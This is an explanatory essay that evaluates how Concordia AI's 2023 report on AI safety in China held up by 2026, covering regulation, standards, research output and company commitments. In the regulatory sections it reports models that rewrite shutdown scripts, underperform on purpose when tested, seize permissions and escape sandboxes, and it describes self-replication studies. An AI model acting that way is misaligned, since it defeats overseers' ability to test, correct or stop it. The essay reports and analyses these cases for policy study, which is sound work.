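# Concordia AI's 2023 report "State of AI Safety in China" and how its judgments about the future held up

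## What was the 2023 report, and what did it say about the future?

On 23 October 2023, Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, published *State of AI Safety in China*, a survey of about 160 pages. It describes what people in China thought and did about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, in six areas: domestic regulation, diplomacy, technical safety research, expert opinion, the self-governance of AI companies and laboratories, and public opinion. Concordia's staff knew of no earlier attempt to cover the whole field.

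Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise, a business with a declared public purpose. It advises on AI safety and governance, supports Chinese safety researchers, and promotes cooperation between China and other countries. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to a biography on a Singapore government website, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023). Kwan Yee Ng, then Concordia's senior program manager, explained the background to the report on a podcast, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Ng said that after ChatGPT launched, some influential voices described AI as a zero-sum contest between China and Western countries, and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Concordia wrote the report to check that argument against the evidence.

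The report came out nine days before the UK AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. Tse attended and shared the report with other participants. According to the next edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Politico and the English-language outlet Sixth Tone covered the report, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, recommended it in the newsletter ChinAI.

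### Frontier AI and anquan

Whether the report's judgments came true depends a good deal on what "frontier AI" includes. Like the Bletchley summit, Concordia focused on frontier AI, and its staff defined the term most explicitly in the 2024 edition. Their definition covered highly capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as tools for bioengineering. It included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but excluded GPT-3 as too weak and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as a low-risk narrow system. An article in The Diplomat (2024) also used this two-part definition.

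Frontier risks are the severe harms that such systems could cause. The main ones are misuse for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People disagreed at the time about how likely these were. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. Concordia set aside lethal autonomous weapons to focus on non-military risks.

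The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is harder to translate, because it can mean either "safety" or "security". Concordia AI used "AI safety" to mean protection against broad harm from AI, whether by accident or misuse. AI security means protecting AI systems themselves from attack. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for content security, which means keeping AI output free of material that the state prohibits or considers harmful. Ding pointed out in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that readers of policy documents and industry papers sometimes cannot tell which sense the writers intend. Where Concordia's staff could not tell either, they wrote "safety/security". The difficulty has lasted. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI as fundamentally different.

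In a draft standard of October 2023, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, proposed that providers of generative AI check 4,000 items of training data by hand, with a pass rate of at least 96 per cent, and test the model's output on 1,000 questions, with a pass rate of at least 90 per cent. The 31 listed hazards included violations of socialist core values, discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. All of them count as *anquan* (safety or security), but none concerns weapons or loss of control. *AI Safety in China #4*, a Concordia AI newsletter issue from just after the summit, made that distinction and added that policymakers could later apply the same testing method to frontier models.

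### What might happen in regulation

Concordia made few outright forecasts. Seven of the report's statements bear most on the future. Six are in the executive summary, and none of them has a probability or a date. The seventh, about city policy in Beijing, comes from elsewhere in the report, and Sixth Tone's account of it includes no probability or date either.

The report's most consequential judgment about the future was that Chinese authorities had built "powerful domestic governance tools" which they were not using against frontier risks, but which "could be employed that way in the future". One tool was the algorithm registry, in force since 2022, in which companies file details of certain algorithms with the government. Another was the security review that public chatbots and image generators have needed since 2023. Companies already had to submit to a regulator, so the regulator could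 add frontier hazards to its reviews without building a new system.

In August 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had gone a step further by publishing an expert draft of a national AI law, which had no official standing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* analysed the draft. Risky AI activities on a "negative list" would need a government permit. Applicants would have to employ staff who understood human supervision of AI, and providers on the list would have to ensure that a person could take over at any moment.

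Ding also thought that regulators could use the registry to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so the idea had support outside Concordia. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because even if regulators never address frontier risks, it remains true that they could have. It is more useful to check whether they did, and whether a company's permission to operate came to depend on it.

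The executive summary also described ethics reviews of research as a system "still under construction". Concordia's staff went further in the newsletter after the summit. In a passage that drew on the report, they wrote that the reviews "may develop into an important tool", depending on how strictly officials enforced them. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments had just finalised the rules. Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research would need a review committee of at least seven people. Outside experts would also have to examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health, before development began. Most other Chinese AI rules applied only once a company offered a service to the public.

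According to Sixth Tone's article, Concordia also thought that the Beijing city government's 2023 measures on general AI "may be a precursor to future national policies". Beijing was home to almost half of China's large language models, and its government had called for benchmarks and assessments of AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, from late 2023, bases this expectation on China's long practice of trying out policies locally before adopting them nationally.

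One difficulty is that safety was a small part of what Beijing did. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes plans that were mostly about computing power, data and subsidies, with sections on ethics and safety research. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Tse was a policy affiliate, so it is not fully independent of Concordia.) National leaders could copy the subsidies and omit the safety provisions. Another difficulty is that GovAI's analysts thought the city was leading efforts to carry out a national change in policy. If they were right, a later national measure that resembled Beijing's might only show that both came from the same central decision.

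### A condition for cooperation

Concordia's staff wrote that successful cooperation with China "hinges on selecting the right international fora for exchanges", since China had a "clear preference" for discussing AI under the United Nations. Recent evidence of this preference was the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's positions that Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October 2023. It supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution for AI. Concordia's newsletter writers expected China to seek a strong presence for developing countries in any such body.

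The preference is a fact about 2023. The claim that success *hinges* on the right forum is much stronger, and it can be read in two ways. If the right forum means the UN, the claim is testable, and there was evidence against it within two weeks, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit the British government had called. If the right forum means any forum that Beijing will accept, the claim is nearly circular, because any success would count as proof that the forum was right.

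### Signs of a trend

In a 2023 document, China's top AI standards body mentioned alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Concordia AI saw this as "suggesting growing attention towards frontier capabilities", though it acknowledged that existing standards dealt mostly with security and robustness.

One mention of a risk in one standards document is weak evidence that a later standard will include a test for it, and other material in the report makes it weaker. Concordia also cited a 2018 white paper from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which called for regulation and assessment of AI systems that might threaten humans, and a 2019 paper in which TC260 raised concerns about algorithmic "self-improvement". Standards writers had therefore been voicing such concerns for five years, yet in 2023 their standards still barely addressed them.

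At least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories had posted preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) on AI safety in the year before the report. Concordia wrote that this "surge" "underscores the escalating interest of Chinese scientists". Much of the work used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers they prefer. Chinese groups had also done internationally notable work on robustness. Some had built safety evaluations for language models, but these did not focus on dangerous capabilities such as help with making weapons.

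Safety research in China had little funding. Sixth Tone reports Concordia's finding that the state had yet to make a major investment in it. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told the outlet that he spent less than 30 per cent of his working time on safety, partly for lack of funding. The count of thirteen groups is also a poor baseline, because in May 2024 Concordia began to require three frontier safety papers in a year for a group to be listed. The list then shrank to eleven groups, even as the monthly number of papers rose.

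### Descriptions that readers may take for forecasts

The remaining two statements are about 2023. Concordia wrote that frontier risk had become "a common topic of debate" among Chinese experts, whereas such worries had been rare before 2020. It cited Chinese signatures on two international open letters and discussions at two conferences, the Zhongguancun Forum and the annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

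Concordia co-hosted and moderated the full-day forum on safety and alignment at the second conference, the BAAI meeting, according to its first newsletter. Sixth Tone's article describes that year's conference as the first to give a whole day to the risks of AGI. So part of the evidence that the subject had gone mainstream was an event Concordia had helped to organise. This makes the forum weaker evidence of a spontaneous change in opinion than it looks, though it did have eminent Chinese speakers, and the open letters are separate evidence.

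Concordia was most critical of companies. It found that Chinese laboratories had "largely adopted a passive approach" to governing frontier risks themselves. Many had published general ethics principles since 2018, and the evaluations they disclosed dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content. Concordia saw one hopeful sign in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), a state-backed association that had announced an alignment project in October 2023. The newsletter's writers thought AIIA "could become a venue" for common standards or commitments.

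Later events cannot show that these two descriptions were wrong. If companies became active in 2025, a reader who had expected them to stay passive would have been wrong, but the report could still have been right that they were passive in 2023.

| Judgment in 2023 | Kind | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators could turn existing tools on frontier risks | Possibility | Approval comes to depend on tests for dangerous abilities or loss of control | Years pass and reviewers still examine only content |
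| Beijing's city measures may be a precursor to national policy | Possibility | National drafters take up the city's safety provisions and show some debt to them | National policy has only the support for computing power and data |
| Cooperation hinges on the right forum | Condition | Talks succeed at the UN and stall elsewhere | China makes substantive commitments outside the UN, or UN talks stall too |
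| A mention of alignment suggests growing attention to frontier capabilities | Sign of a trend | Later standards contain measurable tests | The word recurs without tests |
| Preprints from thirteen laboratories show escalating interest | Sign of a trend | Output grows under a constant definition, and dangerous-capability evaluations appear | Output levels off, or only the definition widens |
| Frontier risk is a common topic among experts | Description | Debate in 2023 at events Concordia had no part in | The same few people account for most of the debate |
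| Companies are largely passive | Description | Company disclosures from 2023 lack frontier tests | Evidence emerges of serious frontier testing in 2023 |

### Public opinion

Concordia did not predict how public opinion would change. It had little evidence to go on, since the surveys it found were old, small or vaguely worded. It wrote that this evidence "weakly suggests" that the Chinese public thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. In one survey, members of the public and AI scholars saw existential risks in AGI but still wanted it to be developed, which Concordia took as a sign that they thought the risks could be controlled.

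The 2024 edition added one poll, from March 2024, in which The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63 per cent of respondents agreed that continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds of the respondents were under 35, so they did not represent the population. The pollsters did not explain "loss of control" or ask people to weigh the danger against the benefits. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, published in The Straits Times in September 2026, reports a journalist's impression that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. The two are compatible, since people can agree that something might happen and hardly think about it. Neither is good enough to measure whether attitudes have changed since 2023.

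### Later editions and Concordia's own position

Concordia has published three further editions. The May 2024 edition is a 107-slide deck on developments since the first report. Another followed in July 2025. The latest came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, according to the list of posts in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In January 2025, Concordia's staff also reviewed 2024 in the newsletter and made projections for 2025, which are separate from the 2023 report.

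Others now rely on this series for basic facts. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), for example, measures Chinese safety research by Concordia's count of papers, which was 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia has thus compiled much of the record that anyone would use to check its 2023 judgments.

Concordia AI also takes part in the field it reports on. In the 2024 edition it disclosed that it takes no government funding but has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, none of them connected with the making of that edition. It also held the post of deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of AIIA, which four central government departments oversee. Concordia runs its own forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which has high-level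 state backing, according to its *Special Edition* on the conference. In October 2026 a delegation briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco on China's approach to safety, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

An organisation in that position has reasons to present China as a serious partner on safety and to stay on good terms with the companies and officials it writes about. Concordia AI's 2023 findings do not seem to have been softened for those reasons. It reported that companies were passive, that evaluations ignored dangerous capabilities, and that the state had yet to fund safety research in earnest. The risk of bias is greater in the report's hopeful statements, which use words like "could" and "suggesting", because the evidence there was thin and left more room for interpretation.

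## Did Chinese regulation turn to frontier risks, as the report said it could?

By September 2026, Chinese officials had turned their attention to frontier risks, and standards writers were publishing warnings about AI models that deceive their testers and disable their own shutdown scripts. But the approval a chatbot needs before release in China still depended on what it tells users, mainly on whether its answers break political and social rules. There was no public sign that officials had used their power to refuse a product because of frontier risks.

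### How generative AI registration works

Under the interim measures of July 2023, a company registering a product first tests it. The current national standard for these tests still lists 31 risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). China Media Project found that the standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The company then files its documentation, including keyword lists and test data.

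Regulators also get access to the model before release so they can check its performance themselves. Both the provincial cyberspace authority and the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), must approve. Concordia AI counted at least 117 registered products by March 2024 and 302 by the end of that year, 238 of them registered in 2024. The older algorithm registry added more than 900 "deep synthesis" algorithms, the kind used for deepfakes, between August 2023 and spring 2024.

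In *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Ng (2024) explained how regulators could use this process against a frontier risk. If they worried that AI might help people make biological weapons, they could tell developers to include that risk in their self-assessments. In practice, TC260 would have to add it to the list of risks and set a pass mark. Companies would run the test and file the results, officials would use their access to repeat it, and CAC would withhold approval from a model that failed.

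This is harder than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a question bank shows whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still have the dangerous knowledge. To test for that knowledge, testers would need experts and a version of the model without its safeguards. Second, Chinese rules apply to providers of AI services and exempt research and the open release of models, according to a *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) summarises. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally, or publish its weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then run and modify), without applying for registration.

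### Most of the frontier provisions bind nobody

| Date | National measure | Frontier risks it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260 technical document on generative AI | Deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, with no tests for any of them | Companies in practice, through registration |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum resolution | None by name | Party and state bodies |
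| September 2024 | TC260 framework 1.0 | Biological and cyber misuse, loss of control | Nobody |
| April 2025 | Three national standards on generative AI | None | Companies in practice, from November 2025 |
| September 2025 | TC260 framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control | Nobody |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | None by name | State bodies, with no new duties for developers |
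| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | None by name | State bodies |
| April 2026 | AI ethics review measures | Left to the reviewers | Universities, institutes and companies |
| September 2026 | TC260 framework 3.0 | Loss of control, deception of testers, autonomous cyberattacks | Nobody |

The measures that cover frontier risks in most detail are voluntary. TC260's document of February 2024 advised providers to pay close attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but its tests dealt with content. When TC260 turned the document into a national standard, it left that passage out of the May 2024 draft, and Concordia AI found that the final version of April 2025 did not restore it. The standard is formally only "recommended", but companies have to file the material it describes in order to register, so it was the text that could most easily have made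 frontier risks a condition of approval.

TC260 may have had nothing reliable to put there. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe AI risk measurement as an immature field in China and elsewhere.

TC260 addressed frontier risks in a separate series of guidance documents, beginning with the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). Version 2.0 also covered catastrophic risks in much more detail than Version 1.0. It warned that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI systems, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click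 control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control. It describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also questions whether people will be able to foresee and control AI that improves itself.

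Events probably had a lot to do with this. The last of those reports resembles an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) attributes a change of view in Beijing to the hacking ability of the best models. Earlier in the year, the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), had led several Chinese agencies to issue warnings within weeks, mostly about data leaks and malicious plug-ins.

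Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it. There is a precedent for guidance becoming binding quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 the ones on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The same list had included standards on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks. TC260's priorities for 2026, as given in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, include agent safety, guardrails and the grading of risks, but nothing on weapons. (Concordia has an interest here: it has since joined the working group that TC260 set up in March 2026 to write AI safety standards.)

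When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged part of the gap. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that compliance testing needed improvement, and that there were still no regular professional tests of safety guardrails, contaminated training data or backdoors in open-source components. If CAC lacked routine tests of guardrails in September 2026, it is unlikely to have been running harder, undisclosed tests for weapons or loss of control.

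### Did the state carry out the plenum's instruction?

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets China's domestic course roughly every five years. The committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. A study guide that Xi Jinping co-edited urged forward-looking prevention. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also judged that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

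In January 2025 Concordia AI projected that this instruction "will certainly be implemented", but acknowledged that the steps were unclear. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, under which the state is to improve risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the state is also to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments under the plan. Those are the tools Concordia had pointed to in 2023, but the plan's only examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

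TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 are more practical. They sort AI incidents into four severity levels and have companies report significant ones to regulators. They leave out loss of control and biological weapons, and they class a model giving out hacking techniques as a content problem.

More than two years after the plenum, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created quickly. Concordia's projection was half right, since the instruction shaped laws, plans and guidance, but the oversight system was unfinished. It was also safe for Concordia to say "certainly", because it set no deadline and didn't define what would count as implementation.

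### The national AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an AI law in June 2023, and in May 2024 it still described the law as "under preparation" for the legislature. Two months later, a legislative official signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally. The State Council's plan for 2025 no longer mentioned a draft law, only legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. Zhang Linghan, who led the CUPL scholars' draft, argued that this was a change of method, with small, targeted rules coming first and a comprehensive law eventually.

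Scholars have continued to draft a comprehensive AI law. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, who leads the drafting group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that posed an extreme risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zhou also conceded that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed such a law. Early in 2026 Zhou's group outlined a fourth version of its draft, which would require developers to assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control over AI.

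In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a third, much shorter proposal. That month two articles in state media opposed a unified law, one arguing that conditions "are not ripe", according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The legislature had promised only more research. Three years after the announcement, there was still no public official draft. The scholars' proposals contain more on extreme risks than they did in 2023, but scholars have no power to decide whether or when a law will pass.

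### Ethics reviews and local policies

Ethics reviews have changed more than Concordia's cautious wording in 2023 suggested. In May 2024 Concordia found no new policy and hardly any information on how institutions ran their reviews. But on 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued binding measures specifically for AI. These keep the two rounds of review from the 2023 rules, first by a committee and then, for high-risk projects, by experts. An earlier draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that qualification.

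These reviews take place before development, so they are the best existing way to examine systems that never become public services. It is less clear how much they will achieve. Institutions can pay an outside centre to do them, but the same centre is not allowed to carry out both rounds for one project. Two state-backed bodies are still writing the standards for assessing risks and for the skills reviewers need. If those standards leave out dangerous capabilities, a committee could approve a risky project after checking only for privacy problems and discrimination.

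The suggestion that Beijing's 2023 municipal measures might be a precursor to national policy has held up less well. Other local governments did follow, and by October 2024 Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or AGI. The legislative official's remarks also suggest that the central government still favoured its usual method of local trials. But none of the national measures since then contains a safety provision that can be traced to Beijing or Shanghai. The Five-Year Plan includes early warning of risks, as local policies did, but its wording closely follows remarks Xi made at a Politburo study session in April 2025, which suggests that the provision came from the central government.

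It is similarly hard to tell whether local governments led on AI development. The Five-Year Plan calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", and the city of Beijing had promoted general AI three years earlier. But the Politburo had also mentioned AGI in 2023, so this goal too may have come from the central leadership. The closest thing to a local lead is that Shanghai and Beijing set up AI safety laboratories in July and September 2024, months before China had a national counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

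### What officials mean by safety

Some critics think that people who look for frontier safety in Chinese policy are misreading *anquan*. China Media Project argued in 2025 that official "AI safety" puts the political security of the regime first. Violations of core socialist values come first in the registration standard's list of risks. A set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped to draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and academic research as a possible form of extremism. China Media Project also asked three approved Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised government policy instead. The third recommended some but added similar praise.

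Alvin Wang Graylin came to much the same conclusion a year later, after visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and content. People close to the regulators had described safety in those terms. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support, and thought cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse was more promising.

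Evidence from Chinese institutions supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, gave loss of control of advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. It also observed that Chinese safety tests focus on compliance with domestic laws and values. Even framework 3.0 uses *anquan* very broadly. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they threaten the supply of chips and software, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority.

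Sheehan and Singer read framework 2.0 more hopefully. They thought it was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later. If so, its passages on weapons and loss of control were a sign of future standards and not just diplomacy. But they agreed with China Media Project that political content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. They disagreed with it about how well the non-binding documents predict future policy.

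So far the critics have the better case on regulation. In the year after Sheehan and Singer wrote, the new binding rules covered ethics committees and AI companions, including a ban on virtual partners for minors, but none required tests for weapons or loss of control. The hopeful reading has gained some support, because framework 3.0 went further on loss of control only weeks after Graylin found regulators uninterested in it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic warn about. Officials mean more than censorship when they speak of safety, but they have so far been willing to enforce only censorship at the point of approval.

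Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, saw a major change in Chinese thinking and a growing network of expert testers. Triolo considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory the most capable of them, but found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. CAC can hold up a product, but much of the expertise to test it for dangerous abilities is outside the agency.

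### How the regulatory judgments held up

Concordia was right that China had tools regulators could use against frontier risks. China still has them, but by autumn 2026 regulators had not visibly used them for this purpose. A reader who took "could be employed that way in the future" to hint that this would happen within three years would have been misled, particularly since TC260 removed frontier risks from the registration standard during that time. The necessary groundwork is more advanced than in 2023, with a working group, a method for grading risks and official descriptions of the dangers. A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities in the registration process would be the change to watch for.

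The judgment on ethics reviews has held up best. Concordia thought they might become an important tool if officials enforced them strictly, and the government has since given them a firmer legal basis and applied them specifically to AI. The measures are only months old, so it is not yet known whether officials will enforce them. The suggestion that Beijing's municipal policies might foreshadow national ones remains unproven. National policy now resembles the city's in places, but there is no clear sign that its safety provisions were drawn from the city's policies.

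## Did safety research and company practice develop as the report suggested?

China's registration process does not test models for dangerous capabilities, so that work is left to researchers and companies. Researchers took up this work faster than Concordia expected. Companies do more than they did in 2023, but in 2026 they were still releasing most of their models without publishing safety results.

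### Counting papers and groups

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. By its count, Chinese institutions published about seven a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put the figure at 50 to 60 a month in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode about a trip in July 2026. EconoTimes reported a similar figure, 57 papers in April 2026, from Concordia's latest edition. Both figures come from Concordia, so neither independently confirms its count.

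Concordia AI counts a paper, including a preprint, if it studies frontier models (mostly large models or AI for scientific research) and Chinese authors contributed substantially. Concordia AI acknowledged that this rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models. It also records each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guided the work, and calls them anchor authors. It considers a research group "key" if at least one member has been an anchor author on three or more papers.

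| Date of count | Papers a month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About 7 (2023 average) | 13, under a looser standard |
| May 2024 | Nearly 15 (previous six months) | 11 |
| December 2024 | 18 (2024 average) | 24 |
| July 2026 | 57 (April 2026) | 28 |

The counts of 13 and 11 groups are not directly comparable, because the later count of 11 used the stricter rule of May 2024. Concordia's staff dropped five groups from the first list, merged two at Tsinghua University whose work the same professor led, and added four.

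The rise to 24 is also hard to interpret. In May 2024, a group's three qualifying papers had to come from the past year. Concordia's January 2025 description of the rule includes no time limit, and by then the database covered about 20 months, up from 13. If older papers still counted, some groups will have qualified only because they had more time to publish. The number of groups then barely grew while the monthly number of papers tripled. Established groups may have become much more productive, or Concordia may have tightened its rule again.

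The paper counts are better evidence, but they are absolute numbers, not a share of Chinese AI research, which was also growing. The rule about frontier models also means that if a researcher switched to language models after years of work on the robustness of small image classifiers, their papers would be counted as new safety work. These two effects are unlikely to explain all of the eightfold rise, but together they could explain a good part of it.

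Labenz also asked AI models how many safety papers a month come out of English-speaking countries. The answers ranged from 50 to a few hundred, too wide a range to show how far behind China is.

### What the researchers worked on

In January 2025 Concordia AI wrote that the steady output during 2024 "might indicate that interest has leveled off", but output later rose. The count for June 2025 was about 36, twice the 2024 monthly average. Single months are noisy, but the April 2026 count was higher still. The same review also guessed, more accurately, that research would probably keep its momentum and might accelerate if agents, robotics or AI for science drew more attention.

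Concordia also expected more work on agents, after counting 17 papers in 2024 with "agent" in the title. Its later newsletters describe papers on agent security and on the risk that agents replicate themselves. The projection was right, though it wasn't hard to make, since developers everywhere were turning their models into agents.

Chinese safety evaluations have begun to cover dangerous capabilities, which the 2023 report found they did not focus on. According to Concordia AI, by May 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published SALAD-Bench, with more than 200 questions in categories such as biological and chemical harm and cyberattacks, and a group at Tianjin University had built tests for power-seeking. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a December 2024 paper from another Chinese group, went beyond question banks to examine whether models can copy themselves.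 The Cognitive Revolution compares it to work by the American group Palisade Research, in which a Chinese open-weight model hacked another server and set up a copy of itself there.

*When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) showed that models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements can fail when their inputs are disturbed. In April 2026 the same group published a defence, STRONG-VLA, which trained a model first to withstand such disturbances and then to perform its task. The model kept much of its protection after the second stage.

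Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was a small part of Chinese safety research in early 2024. Its share grew that year, and Labenz found more of it in 2026. One example, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, starts from the concern that training makes a model behave well on the surface without changing its internal representations.

Funding is still a weak point. Of the 28 key groups, 20 are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly a tenth of the papers. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino, who thinks independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". One exception is a safety hub at Tsinghua University. Labenz attended its opening in July 2026, where the organisers said their funding came from neither the government nor the university.

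### Promises without frameworks

In May 2024 Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up now also known as Z.ai, joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, agreed to a set of domestic safety commitments through AIIA. They promised to take suitable safety measures for open-source releases and to do more research on frontier safety. About a year earlier, in 2023, Concordia's newsletter writers had thought that AIIA could become a venue for such commitments.

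The companies have been slower to act on what they signed. The Seoul signers had agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the commitments, and in 2026 Labenz still counted the missing frameworks as a failure. AI Frontiers also noted that DeepSeek did not sign the slightly expanded version of the domestic commitments that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, presented in July 2025.

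Western companies have fallen short too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published their pledges in some detail, while Chinese signers gave outsiders much less to check their conduct against.

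The nearest Chinese equivalent was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia in July 2025. It sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, beyond which developers should suspend development or deployment. The framework does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### How much do companies disclose?

For the 2026 edition, Concordia's staff found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not with every model. A much bleaker figure appeared in October 2026, when China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of them.

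Both findings can be true because Concordia counted a company as disclosing if it had done so at least once recently, while SemiAnalysis counted every release over nearly six years. Nine companies could hardly have produced 857 flagship models, so the total must include many minor versions. It is more worrying that only nine models had test results available at or before launch, because a company cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them if a later test goes badly.

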